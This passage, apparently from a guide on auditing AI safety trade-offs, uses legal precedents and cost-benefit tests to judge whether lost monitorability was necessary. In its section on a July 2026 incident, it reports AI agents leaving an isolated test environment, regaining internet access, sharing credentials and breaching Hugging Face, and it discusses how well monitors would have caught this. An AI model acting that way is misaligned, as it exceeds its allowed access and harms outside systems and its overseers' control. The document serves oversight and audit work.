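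A purpose can also be too broad. If the auditor wrote "make a useful model", last year's model would qualify as an alternative. American courts have often accepted fairly narrow purposes. In *Northwest Envtl. Defense Ctr. v. Wood* (1996), a federal court in Oregon upheld a permit to fill 10.4 acres of wetland for a chip factory because substantial evidence showed that the electronics company had legitimate economic reasons for its plans. The judges in *Louisiana Wildlife Federation, Inc. v. York* held that the Army Corps of Engineers has a duty to take the applicant's objectives into account. In *Alexandria Historical Restoration and Preservation Commission v. Federal Highway Administration*, the Justice Department defended the decision to drop ten-lane versions of a highway project by arguing that they wouldn't relieve congestion, which was the project's purpose.

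These cases suggest that an auditor should include a deadline, budget or score in the purpose if documents written before anyone favoured B show that the company needed it for a reason unrelated to B. If the condition first appears alongside B, the auditor should leave it out and check which other options then qualify.

*Simmons* states the law as it stood in 1997. The government has since withdrawn the regulations the judges quoted, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to defer substantially to agencies in environmental reviews. A lawyer might hesitate to rely on *Simmons* today, but its reasoning about purposes is still useful in an audit. A more important difference for an AI auditor is that Marion's objectors could sue. The Act left the final choice to the agency, but a court could stop the project until the agency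 had looked at the alternatives. If a company hasn't looked at them, an auditor working under contract can usually only report that.

### Seven kinds of alternative

People who have spent months on a design tend to think of alternatives as other designs. A list of the kinds of alternatives helps the auditor look beyond other designs.

| Kind | Example for the invented company | What could rule it out |
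|---|---|---|
| Another design | Keep A, or return to a design that lost an early trial | No other design came near the score |
| The same design with a compensating safeguard | B with a second monitor that reads the model's internal state | Both monitors miss the same actions |
| More computing | C, which is A run with 30% more computing | The company couldn't get or pay for the computing |
| Delay | Three more months of work on A | A's score had stopped rising |
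| Narrower release | B only for tasks whose results a person checks | The company couldn't enforce the restriction |
| A limit shared with rivals | An agreement that nobody uses designs like B | Rivals or regulators refused |
| Not proceeding | Keep the previous model on sale | Rarely impossible, so the company has to argue that the gain is worth having |

The auditor should also consider combinations of alternatives. Six weeks of extra work on A plus 15% more computing might achieve what neither could alone, and a company that tested each measure separately would have missed that option.

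Compensating safeguards need particular care because they are the option companies most often offer after the decision. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) compares several methods that could supplement or replace reading the chain of thought. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal state, work without written reasoning, but they need labelled examples of misbehaviour and will probably struggle with kinds nobody anticipated. Monitoring actions is easy and already in use, though it can miss a harmful intention until the model acts on it.

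Suppose the company adds a probe to B, and the probe catches 60% of the bad actions that the existing monitor misses. The miss rate would fall from 15% to 0.15 × 0.4 = 6%. But the company can't infer the 60% from the probe's overall catch rate, because the probe and the existing monitor may miss many of the same actions. It has to test the probe on actions that the existing monitor missed.

### Design C

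The refused budget request of 24 February was for a larger trial of a third design, C. According to the trial log, C is design A run with 30% more computing per task. In a small trial, C scored 85 and the monitor caught 94% of planted bad actions. Because these results were measured, they replace the figures assumed earlier for A with twice the computing.

| Design | Capability score | Planted bad actions caught | Missed per 1,000 | Computing per task (B = 100) |
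|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95% | 50 | 100 |
| B | 85 | 85% | 150 | 100 |
| C | 85 | 94% | 60 | 130 |

The company had compared B with A and concluded that it was giving up detection for capability. But C is as capable as B and misses 90 fewer bad actions per 1,000. B's only advantage over C is that it costs less to run, so the company has given up detection to save money. If B costs $10 million a month to run, and cost rises in proportion to the computing used, C would cost $13 million.

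The company's choice may still have been reasonable. It may have had no spare computing, so that running C would have meant serving fewer customers or giving slower answers. The trial of C was also small. If it used 100 planted actions and B's used 200, the 95% interval for the nine-point difference in detection runs from about 2 to 16 points. The capability score needs the same scrutiny, because C might do worse on longer or more varied tasks.

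However, the company can no longer defend its original trade-off claim without accounting for C. It could revise the claim to say that no other design scored 85 at B's running cost, and that may well be true. It would then have to argue that saving $3 million a month justifies the extra misses. The board never considered that question because it was told the trade-off was for capability.

### Asking outsiders and dissenters

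As in the interviews, the auditor should ask for ideas before showing anyone a list. Researchers at other organisations can contribute, as well as current and former staff. The auditor can describe the purpose without revealing anything confidential about A or B, and so can share it with outsiders whom the company would never allow to see the designs.

Suggestions are most useful when they are specific. Marion's objectors named a lake, a pipeline and a distance, and the appeal judges treated this as a concrete alternative the Corps should have examined. In *Friends of the Capital C.T. v. United States Army Corps*, objectors to a Maryland transit line argued that the Corps had failed to consider certain bus alternatives, but did not specify which ones. The district court upheld the permit. An auditor should ask each contributor for a rough score, miss rate, cost and date, plus some reason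 to believe the figures.

Next to each option, the auditor records who dropped it, when, why and on what evidence. "Too expensive" is incomplete without a price and a budget. Suppose the finance director refused the trial of C because there was "no computing available this quarter". The auditor can check that quarter's computing schedule, and may find that the company had spare capacity and gave it to another project. That choice might have been reasonable, but it is not the reason the director gave.

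The auditor shouldn't pad the list of alternatives to look thorough. The *Simmons* judges accepted that an agency need not examine every conceivable alternative, since comparing them takes time and money. An option that nobody can describe well enough to test needs only one line.

### Who has to prove that no alternative exists

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Companies generally need the European Commission's authorisation to sell or use a very hazardous substance once the EU has put it on a special list and a cut-off date has passed. If the company can't show that it adequately controls the risk, the Commission may authorise a use only when the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

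In 2013 DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling two lead-based pigments, one yellow and one red, for six uses each. The pigments are bright and durable, so they are popular for steel bridges, warning signs and road markings. They also cause cancer and harm human reproduction. During the review, two EU member states and Norway said nobody in their countries used these pigments in yellow road paint, and one of the member states had banned that use 20 years earlier. The Commission authorised all six uses in 2016 anyway, on condition that buyers used the pigments only where nothing else performed well enough. Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2019.

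The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected its main arguments in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). The Commission argued that the lower court had demanded impossible proof, since technical assessments always involve uncertainty. The judges replied that the lower court had not demanded certainty. The Commission could accept negligible doubts after a detailed examination, but it could not grant an authorisation based on unconfirmed assumptions. It also could not authorise the pigments first and collect evidence about alternatives afterwards, which it had effectively done by requiring users to report on alternatives by mid-2017.

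The judges also recognized that requiring buyers to use the pigments only where necessary restricted nothing, because the law already required that. AI companies can easily write conditions of this kind. If the invented company adopts a policy of using B "only where no more monitorable design would do", an auditor still has to find out whether a more monitorable design would have worked.

The Commission had also conceded that alternatives were on the market, but argued that it could reject them because they did not perform quite as well. The judges said that a decision based on zero loss of performance would be unlawful, because hardly any hazardous substance would then be replaced. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for an AI auditor, because a company that rejects every design scoring below 85 is also demanding zero loss of performance. C would still belong on the list if it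 had scored 84. How large a shortfall to accept is decided later, in the verdict.

Annulling the decision would have removed the yearly limits of 2,100 and 900 tonnes on DCC Maastricht's pigment sales. The company had applied in time, so the transitional rules would have let it keep selling without a valid decision. The Court therefore kept the flawed decision in force until the Commission made a new one. An auditor who recommends withdrawing design B should likewise check what the company would run in its place. It might be the previous model, which missed 20% of planted bad actions in the earlier example.

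A strict test also affects which alternatives get developed. An official at the Swedish Chemicals Agency welcomed the General Court's 2019 judgment as good for companies already developing less dangerous substitutes. If auditors accept "we had no alternative" without proof, an AI company that pays for research into monitorable designs gets nothing for it, and may look worse because its records contain more alternatives for an auditor to find.

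The burden of proof should fall on the developer in AI too, since it holds nearly all the evidence. REACH also lets companies that can't switch immediately submit a substitution plan. According to ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, the plan has to list the actions and their timing, with reasons and the remaining uncertainties. The invented company could release B with a dated plan to move to C as more computing power becomes available.

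AI designs have no comparable market in alternatives. Sweden could point to other paints that people had used on roads for years, but the best alternative to an AI design may exist only as a trial that one company ran once and never published. A public consultation like the EU's would probably turn up general ideas about AI architecture rather than the log for design C.

### How the wording of the test changes the list

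The US government's rules on risky pathogen research included a similar test. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) set conditions for federally funded work with pathogens that might cause a pandemic and that researchers had made more transmissible or virulent. One condition was that there be "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" with less risk. HHS, the US health department, adopted the wording for its own funding decisions.

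"Equally efficacious" seems to exclude a method that would provide most of the knowledge at a fraction of the risk, which is the mistake the European judges later criticised. "The same question" is also restrictive. Scientists who ask which mutations would make a virus spread through the air may have to work with those mutations, but if their aim is earlier warning of a pandemic, better surveillance of wild viruses might help just as much. NSABB (2022), a US advisory board on biosecurity, proposed in a draft that reviewers look for safer ways of obtaining "the benefits sought in the research". An AI auditor should follow the draft and ask why the company wanted the five points. If it wanted them for one group of programming customers, a specialised version of A might have been enough.

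HHS has described three projects that it reviewed under its 2017 framework. For two of them, the reviewers found no feasible, equally effective method with less risk, and recommended changes that became conditions of the funding. They considered part of the third project acceptable with extra precautions, but the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which was funding it, moved all the money to approaches that didn't involve enhanced pathogens. Three cases are too few to show how well the test worked, but the third shows that whoever controls the budget can choose a safer alternative even after reviewers have approved the riskier one.

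The government no longer uses this test. On 20 July 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2017 guidance and a policy from 2024. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition combines the potential for serious harm to society with seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. An independent body reviews borderline proposals to make sure they don't fall within the ban. In those cases researchers still have to weigh risks against benefits and plan changes that keep their experiments out of the banned category, but they no longer have to show that no safer method exists.

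A ban on a category of research saves reviewers from arguing about alternatives case by case, as would a rule against certain AI architectures. But it treats a project with no safe substitute the same as one with several. The pathogen policy also works mainly through federal money. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that stopping such research at all US organisations would take further legislation, and that a working group would look into privately funded work. Leading AI companies pay for most of their own research, so conditions on government grants would affect few of the decisions discussed here.

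### Who controls each alternative

An alternative can be technically sound and still have no chance, because the person who knows about it can't pay for it or the person who can pay never hears of it. For each option, the auditor should find out who could have proposed, funded, tested and vetoed it, and who had the relevant information. The invented company's table might look like this:

| Alternative | Propose | Fund | Test | Veto | Holds the information |
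|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another design | Any engineer | Head of research | Research team | Head of research | Research team |
| B with a second monitor | Head of monitoring | Finance director | Monitoring team | Head of research | Monitoring team |
| C, with more computing | Any engineer | Finance director | Research and monitoring teams | Finance director | Research team (scores), monitoring team (misses) |
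| Three-month delay | Head of research | Finance director | Research team | Chief executive | Research and sales teams |
| Narrower release | Any department head | Chief executive, through lost sales | Monitoring team | Chief executive | Sales team |
| Limit shared with rivals | Any company or a government | Each company | Outside evaluators | Any rival whose consent is essential | Each company, for its own models |
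| Not proceeding | Chief executive or board | Shareholders, through lost sales | Finance team, by forecast | Board | Finance team |

The table may show why C was not chosen. The finance director could veto it without seeing the monitoring results. The head of monitoring had those results but no budget, and the head of research, who chose B, may never have seen C's scores and misses side by side. An auditor who finds this pattern can recommend a simple remedy, such as attaching monitoring results to every computing request.

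The pathogen rules deal with the same problem by dividing the work. In 2017, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advised agencies to put the review in an office that does not report to the head of the unit funding the research. Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist has to state in writing whether a project might fall within the ban. If it might, an institutional panel of at least five members with no conflict of interest assesses the risks. The independent federal body then makes its recommendation to the agency that decides on funding. The federal body may also audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern. An AI company could likewise have an auditor check a random sample of the design decisions its staff recorded as having no safety cost.

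The company could have taken six of the seven options without a rival's consent, though some depended on suppliers for chips or investors for money. The auditor should check whether the company asked for more and was refused, or only assumed it would be refused. If the company promised a customer a model by September, it created that deadline itself. The auditor should record breaking the promise as a drawback of delay, not as proof that delay was impossible. In *Simmons*, Marion had agreed to supply the water district if Marion built the dam, but the judges said that a private agreement could not limit the public interest in the environment.

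The shared limit belongs in a separate part of the table, because no company can agree to it alone. The auditor should record what the company did about it, such as whether it approached rivals or a government and what they replied. Finding out whether they would have agreed is a separate investigation. A company that files all the safer options under "needs industry coordination" may be overlooking several that it could have adopted immediately on its own.

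The column on information also shows which options an outsider could have tested. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its reasoning models' chain of thought instead of the original text, as a deliberate safety measure, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw text. Google displays its models' full thinking in one of its consoles but not through its programming interface. A researcher with ordinary customer access therefore can't test a new monitor on the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models. If OpenAI rejected such a monitor because nobody had shown that it worked, the auditor should note that OpenAI was one of the few organisations that could have tested it.

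### What an untested proposal from outside is worth

In November 2026 Watts and Sokol, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an architecture that developers could monitor without relying on the chain of thought. Many large models already have a "mixture of experts" structure, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. These experts usually specialise in ways that people find hard to interpret. Watts and Sokol want developers to assign dangerous subjects to particular experts and larger modules, and to train the model so that it has to use them for those subjects.

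A general "commander" would plan and pass work either to a general module or to specialist modules in subjects such as virology and hacking. Shared layers would then turn the results into an answer. The commander would contain separate experts for skills such as deception and long-term planning. A monitor would record which parts the model used for each piece of text. Heavy use of the virology module might only mean that a student had asked about viruses. If the model also made unusual use of the experts in deception and evading detection, the developer could switch off the virology module, restrict the model's tools or alert a person.

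It might be hard for a model to hide its use of a module without losing the ability that the module provides. Monitoring module use could also take little compute, because no second language model would have to read long reasoning texts. But it would show only the subjects involved and reveal much less about the plan than an honest chain of thought could.

Nobody has built the design. Watts and Sokol base their hopes on earlier methods that have confined knowledge to parts of small models. They report that one of these cost around 6% and suspect that their own would cost about the same. They also list several ways it could fail:

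- Dangerous knowledge may leak into the shared parts of the model.
- A model may combine harmless skills, such as general chemistry and planning, so that no single module gives it away.
- Reinforcement learning may push abilities out of their compartments, as it can push reasoning out of the chain of thought.
- Developers would probably have to build the structure in from the start of training, because adding it later is likely to work less well.

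The proposal can't disprove the invented company's claim of a trade-off, because nobody knows how well this architecture would score or how many bad actions its monitor would catch. It would also be unfair to judge a decision made in March by a paper published in November. But several of the methods the paper combines are older. One way of training separate experts for separate subjects dates from 2021, and researchers published a method for confining knowledge to chosen parts of a model in December 2025. The auditor can fairly ask whether anyone at the company had suggested using these methods, and what happened to the suggestion.

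Watts and Sokol say how to test their proposal, which makes it more useful than a general call for safer designs. They describe five experiments, starting with a small model trained from scratch on artificial tasks. The first three would measure whether the monitor detects the use of a skill when the model writes no reasoning, whether removing a module removes the skill, and how much capability the design loses compared with an ordinary mixture of experts. Ideally, they want that loss to be below 10% in early tests. The fourth would train the model to avoid a module and check whether the skill disappears or moves elsewhere, and the fifth would try to convert an existing model. Watts and Sokol expect the first two experiments to succeed in at least some versions. They would give up on a version if, for example, the monitor's signal proved useless and removing the modules left the dangerous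 skills intact.

Researchers outside the large companies could run at least the smaller experiments. One outside study of a related design question, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), compares the monitorability of models that reason in text with that of models that reason in internal states. A good result on a small model would justify a larger trial, but would not show that the design works at the scale of B. Only a company with the budget for a frontier model could test that, so it can't fairly count the lack of large-scale evidence against the idea.

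No company can test every published design, and a critic could produce untested ideas faster than a developer could examine them. The auditor might ask for a small trial only if the proposal explains how it would reduce the loss under review, gives a plausible estimate of its cost, and describes a test that would cost little compared with the main training run. Watts and Sokol's proposal probably meets these conditions, although their cost estimate comes from a different method. If the company had already tried something similar and lost 20% of its capability, the auditor would learn far more from the log of that trial than from the proposal.

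## Telling a necessary trade-off from an avoidable one

After listing the alternatives, the auditor will usually find more evidence about some than others. The company may have tested one option twice, discussed another in a meeting and never looked at the rest. Before giving a verdict, the auditor has to decide how much each piece of evidence can prove, and who should bear the consequences when evidence is missing.

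### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A tested alternative that is better on one count and no worse on the other | The gain did not require the loss | Whether the alternative cost more or took longer |
| An experiment that removes only the disputed feature | How much of the gain and the loss the feature caused | Whether a different feature would have given the same gain |
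| A search for safer designs with as much effort as the search for capable ones | A better design is hard to find | Whether one exists |
| A replay of past events with the missing safeguard | Whether and when the safeguard would have raised an alarm | What people would have done about the alarm |
| Expert judgement alone | Which of these tests to run first | Whether the expert is right |

If another design matches B's score and misses fewer bad actions, then the score did not require B's misses. This evidence is so strong because nobody has to decide how many missed actions a point of capability is worth. But the result depends on which criteria the auditor uses, since C is safer than B but costs more to run. A company that dislikes the result may propose more criteria, such as speed or ease of use, so the auditor should accept only those that mattered to the company when it made the decision.

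"No worse" also needs a large enough test, and the auditor should decide how small a difference counts as equal before seeing the scores.

An ablation, which removes only the disputed feature, can show whether that feature caused the safety loss. Suppose B differs from A in two ways: it passes data through its layers twice, and it was trained on more programming tasks. The company trains a version of B without the second pass and changes nothing else. If this version scores 84 and the monitor catches 94% of its bad actions, the second pass added one point of capability and caused nearly all of the loss. The company could have gained the other four points from the programming tasks alone. If the score instead falls to 80 and detection stays at 85%, the second pass produced the gain but not the loss, and the auditor should look for the cause in the training data.

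Engineers usually tune a model's settings around its features, so they should retune the version without the disputed feature before comparing it with the original. Otherwise the feature will look more valuable than it is.

These experiments can refute a claim that the trade-off was necessary, but supporting that claim requires a search for a safer design. The search has to be as thorough as the one that produced the capable design, in researchers' time, computing and number of trials. Suppose the company ran 40 trials to raise the score and two to reduce the misses. If a safer design existed and each trial had a 10% chance of finding it, two trials would fail to find it 81% of the time, while 40 would fail only about 1.5% of the time. Real trials are less independent, since a team tends to try variations on one idea, so the auditor should ask how different the designs were. The auditor should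 also ask whether the team measured misses in every trial, since many companies will have recorded only the capability score.

A replay runs recorded activity past a safeguard that was missing at the time. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when it reran past episodes of misbehaviour with new safeguards. A replay tests a monitor on real events with little effort, but the recorded activity can't change in response to the safeguard. It can show when an alarm would have sounded, but not whether anyone would have responded. The company being audited should also replay ordinary days to check for false alarms, because a monitor that raises an alarm every hour will raise one during an incident even if it hasn't detected the problem.

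Experts may be the only source of evidence about a design that nobody can afford to build. They are most useful if they give a numerical prediction and their reasons before any test, so that the auditor can compare the prediction with the results.

### Who has to prove the claim

The developer should have to prove that a safety loss was necessary, because it makes the claim and chose which experiments to pay for. European chemicals law puts a similar burden on applicants, as British safety law does on employers.

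An auditor who calls a safety loss avoidable needs evidence of an alternative that would have worked. If nobody tested the alternatives, the auditor can conclude only that the company has not shown the loss to be necessary, not that it was avoidable.

That verdict still needs consequences, because otherwise a company would do better by never testing anything. The company should stop telling its board and the public that it had no choice. If a test is still possible and costs little compared with the main training run, the company should run it by an agreed date and limit the model's use until then. The auditor should report whether anyone proposed the test at the time and was refused.

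### Redwood's model of safety and usefulness

When the safer option is less useful, an auditor can consider the trade-off using the model in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. It describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. This amount is the developer's safety budget. People who want more safety can invent safeguards that give up less usefulness, so that the same budget provides more protection, or they can persuade the developer to increase the budget.

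A developer trades efficiently if it chooses the safeguards that reduce risk most per unit of cost. Suppose the second monitor from the earlier example would cut B's misses from 150 to 60 per 1,000 and cost $1 million a month. C achieves the same reduction for $3 million. An efficient developer would choose the monitor and could spend the other $2 million elsewhere. If a company pays $3 million to avoid 20 misses in one product and refuses to pay $1 million to avoid 90 in another with similar risks, a small budget can't explain its choices.

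This distinction affects what the auditor recommends. A company that has overlooked cheap safeguards needs to search for them more thoroughly, while one that already uses them all needs to spend more or accept less capability.

Redwood describes two situations where the model applies. One is a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the concerns of people who want safety but is under pressure, perhaps from a competitor a year behind. The other is a developer that cares less about the danger but makes concessions to people who do, such as valuable staff who might resign. If those people can choose the concessions, they will ask for the ones that reduce risk most relative to what the developer gives up.

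The model works badly when a developer is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, because the developer will then choose safeguards that please them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. Redwood says this also applies to outside risk assessors, who have to concentrate on points they can justify to their audience, so the company will too. Trade-off auditors are in the same position. If they always ask for the share of planted bad actions caught, companies will improve that figure, possibly while making real detection worse.

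A legal limit on the total risk a company may create would in theory restore efficient trade-offs, since the company could meet the limit in the least burdensome way. Redwood considers such a limit implausible. It expects AI companies to run risks so high that governments would take far more drastic action if they agreed with Redwood's estimates, and it expects official assessments to understate those risks.

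Developers can also use Redwood's model to argue for accepting a safety cost. In the model, a reasonable developer that gets ahead will spend more on safety if extra capability is worth less and less to it. Redwood adds that this effect is weaker than it sounds because advances spread between companies. An auditor who hears this argument should ask whether the company's safety spending rose after its last gain in capability.

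### Gross disproportion

Redwood's model describes how a developer allocates its safety budget, but not how large that budget should be. British safety law has an answer for employers, which comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive.

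The law required the National Coal Board to do what was "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith said that this meant less than everything physically possible. The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them. According to the entry *Edwards v National Coal Board* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the decisive fact was that only some of the roadways needed support. The Board had not worked out which ones, so it had never calculated the cost on which its argument relied.

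The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, has turned the judgment into guidance for its inspectors. Inspectors compare the cost of a precaution with the benefit of the reduced risk. Refusing the precaution is justified only if its cost exceeds the benefit by more than a certain multiple, which HSE calls a "proportion factor". HSE thinks this factor should rise with the risk but gives no formula for it.

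Several of HSE's rules apply well to AI:

- A company's ability to afford the precaution is irrelevant, so a start-up can't accept more danger than a rich competitor on the ground that it is poor.
- Costs include installation, running and lost productivity, minus any benefit the precaution brings to the company.
- If a precaution is too expensive everywhere, the company still has to consider it where the risk is highest or the cost lowest.
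- The company should choose the option with the lowest remaining risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. A much cheaper option with less protection isn't acceptable.
- If the business could not exist without a certain design, HSE will not reject the design, but the company still has to reduce its risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare.

HSE also distinguishes new plant from old, because adding a safeguard later usually costs more. For design B, the relevant cost is therefore what it was in March, before the main training run began.

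Not everyone accepts HSE's reading. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, published in SHP, a trade magazine for safety professionals, points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act on which HSE now relies. SHP also reports that Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test as unjustified in the later case of *Baker*. These rules were written for employers, so an auditor who applies them to an AI developer is choosing a standard. The audit report should say so and also give the result of an ordinary cost-benefit test.

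### A monitoring system that costs $20 million

Suppose the invented company could buy a monitoring system for $20 million a year. Its experts think the system would cut the yearly chance of an accident costing $1 billion from 2% to 0.5%. The expected benefit is (0.02 − 0.005) × $1 billion = $15 million a year.

On a plain cost-benefit test, the company should not buy the system, since it would pay $20 million for a benefit of $15 million. With a disproportion factor of 3, it would have to pay up to 3 × $15 million = $45 million, so it must buy the system. The decision changes at a factor of 20 / 15, or about 1.33. If the auditor reports that number, readers who would have chosen a different factor can see whether their choice would change the decision.

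The probabilities matter just as much, and here they are guesses. The cost and the size of the accident are the same throughout the table.

| Yearly chance without monitoring | With monitoring | Expected benefit | Plain test | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | $25 million | Buy | Buy |
| 2% | 0.5% | $15 million | Refuse | Buy |
| 1% | 0.25% | $7.5 million | Refuse | Buy |
| 1% | 0.5% | $5 million | Refuse | Refuse |
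| 0.5% | 0.125% | $3.75 million | Refuse | Refuse |

Experts who agree that an accident is unlikely could easily disagree about whether the yearly risk is 2% or 0.5%. A company has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without an accident if the risk is 2%, and a 95% chance if it is 0.5%. Ten years without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence about which risk the company had been running.

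The size of the loss is uncertain too. If the accident would cost $5 billion, the benefit in the original case rises to $75 million and the system passes even the plain test. The auditor should also check whose losses the company counted. If half of the $1 billion loss would fall on other people and the company left that half out, the calculated benefit drops from $15 million to $7.5 million, though the danger is the same.

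Because the inputs are so weak, the auditor should calculate how large a reduction in risk would make the monitoring required. At a factor of 3, the monitoring is required if it reduces the chance of the accident by at least 0.67 percentage points. On the plain test, the threshold is 2 points. Experts may find it easier to say whether the reduction reaches 0.67 points than to estimate it exactly. If they can't say, the company, which bears the burden of proof, has not shown that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

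### The monitoring that was not running in July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was already monitoring many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and most internal use of coding agents. Its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on this test, which saved computing but left the test without that protection.

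OpenAI said it had concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest, and it has not claimed that it had to leave the monitors off. That focus explains why other work came first, but a test that encourages models to hack, and runs them with fewer safeguards than customers get, seems to belong near the top of any list of risky activities.

Some of the missing safeguards would have interfered with the test. A filter that blocks hacking requests, for example, prevents a company from measuring how well its models can hack. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its coding product could cut the rate at which the models attacked systems outside the task by more than 99%, but they might also have changed the ability OpenAI was trying to measure. A monitor that reads the models' reasoning and alerts staff doesn't have to affect the score unless someone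 stops the run, so OpenAI could have measured the same capability with the monitor on. The only clear drawback was the extra computing and staff time.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to computing, so monitoring a hypothetical test that used $5 million of computing would have cost about $1 million. If a break-in would do $100 million of damage, the plain test requires monitoring that reduces the chance of a break-in by at least one percentage point. With a factor of 3, a reduction of a third of a point is enough. Even if monitoring everything was too expensive, OpenAI could have started with the most dangerous places, as with the mine roadways. The 20% estimate describes the wider August system and varies between workloads, so the older system might have cost more or less on this hypothetical test.

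It is harder to establish whether the monitors would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI said in August that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, reports a replay in which the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company believes staff would have had time to step in "well before" the models reached external services.

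Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. An auditor would ask which events OpenAI used to measure the 30 hours. In OpenAI's August timeline, the agents regained internet access on 8 July, shared working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and extracted secrets from the company's systems on 11 July.

An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool had already warned OpenAI on 27 June, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the warning did not stop the evaluation. False alarms are another problem. By October, according to Diario TI, only alerts about frontier training could wake staff at any hour, and most other alerts were limited to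 working hours. A 30-hour margin would cover a night's delay but not a whole weekend.

A real case in September is better evidence that the response now works. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning. But its staff had recently experienced a major incident, and might have reacted more slowly in early July.

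### Allowing for hindsight

The replay tested a system that OpenAI expanded after the incident. For its wider review of past activity, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the behaviour involved. It is not clear how much of that improvement went into the replayed system. A fair test would use OpenAI's monitor and its instructions as they were on 7 July.

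The monitor in use until 21 July was weaker. METR and Redwood tested it and found, as Diario TI reports, that about 10% of the coding traffic it was supposed to cover might have gone unreviewed between May and July. They also found other weaknesses that could delay or prevent a review. The replay is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI can detect now than of what it gave up in July.

Hindsight can distort how an auditor judges the decision as well as the test. Once a break-in has happened, it seems to have been certain, and almost any safeguard seems worth the money. The auditor should use only what OpenAI knew beforehand. It knew that the test involved hacking with reduced safeguards, and that it had monitors it could use elsewhere. In late May, an internal team had also seen an agent reach the internet without permission. But OpenAI says the leaders who responded to a related security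 problem on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication with each other was.

An auditor can limit hindsight bias by giving outside experts descriptions of 20 tests from that summer, including the hacking test, without saying what happened in any of them. The experts then choose which tests to monitor with a limited budget. If most of them choose the hacking test, the auditor has reason to think that OpenAI should have monitored it too. This requires experts who haven't followed the news, or descriptions with the recognisable details removed.

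The public evidence suggests that OpenAI could have avoided leaving the test unmonitored by using about a fifth more computing for it. The evidence that this option existed is strong, because OpenAI was using similar monitors elsewhere, but the evidence that monitoring would have prevented the breach is only moderate. Outsiders also can't tell whether someone rejected the idea or nobody raised it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so earlier decisions about monitoring were outside their review. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, criticizes OpenAI's own report for including none of its employees' reasoning.

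### Four verdicts

An auditor can place most trade-offs in one of four categories.

| Verdict | When to use it | What it would take for design B |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | A serious search found no feasible alternative with nearly all of the gain and a smaller loss | Forty varied trials, all measured for misses, with no design close to B's score and fewer misses |
| Avoidable | An alternative gave nearly all of the gain with a smaller loss, at little or no extra cost or delay | A version of B without the second pass that scores 84, misses 6% and costs the same |
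| Avoidable at a stated price | Such an alternative existed but needed more money, computing or time | C, at $3 million a month |
| Not shown | Nobody has tested enough to tell | No trial of C and no serious search |

A finding of "avoidable at a stated price" means that the company could have avoided the trade-off. The auditor should state what that would have required before discussing whether the company should have done it, which is a separate judgment. Otherwise the company can argue that the alternative was unreasonable without admitting that it existed.

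B belongs in this category because of the small trial of C. The company had the trial log before it chose B on 12 March, so the verdict doesn't depend on hindsight. But if no supplier could have provided the computing C needed in time at any price, C was not feasible, and the auditor would have to consider delay instead.

C would have cost an extra $36 million a year. Suppose B's yearly chance of a $1 billion accident is proportional to its misses. C would remove 60% of that chance, so the company should have paid for C if the chance under B was at least 6% on the plain test, or at least 2% with a factor of 3. The company never estimated this chance, so it has no figures to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate, as the British rule would require.

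A larger trial could still change the verdict. If C scored only 82, it would no longer offer nearly all of B's gain, and B would move to "not shown", because nobody has tested three more months of work on A. For $1 million a month, the second monitor might also cut misses as much as C does, which would reduce the stated price by two thirds.

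## Testing the argument that a competitor would do it anyway

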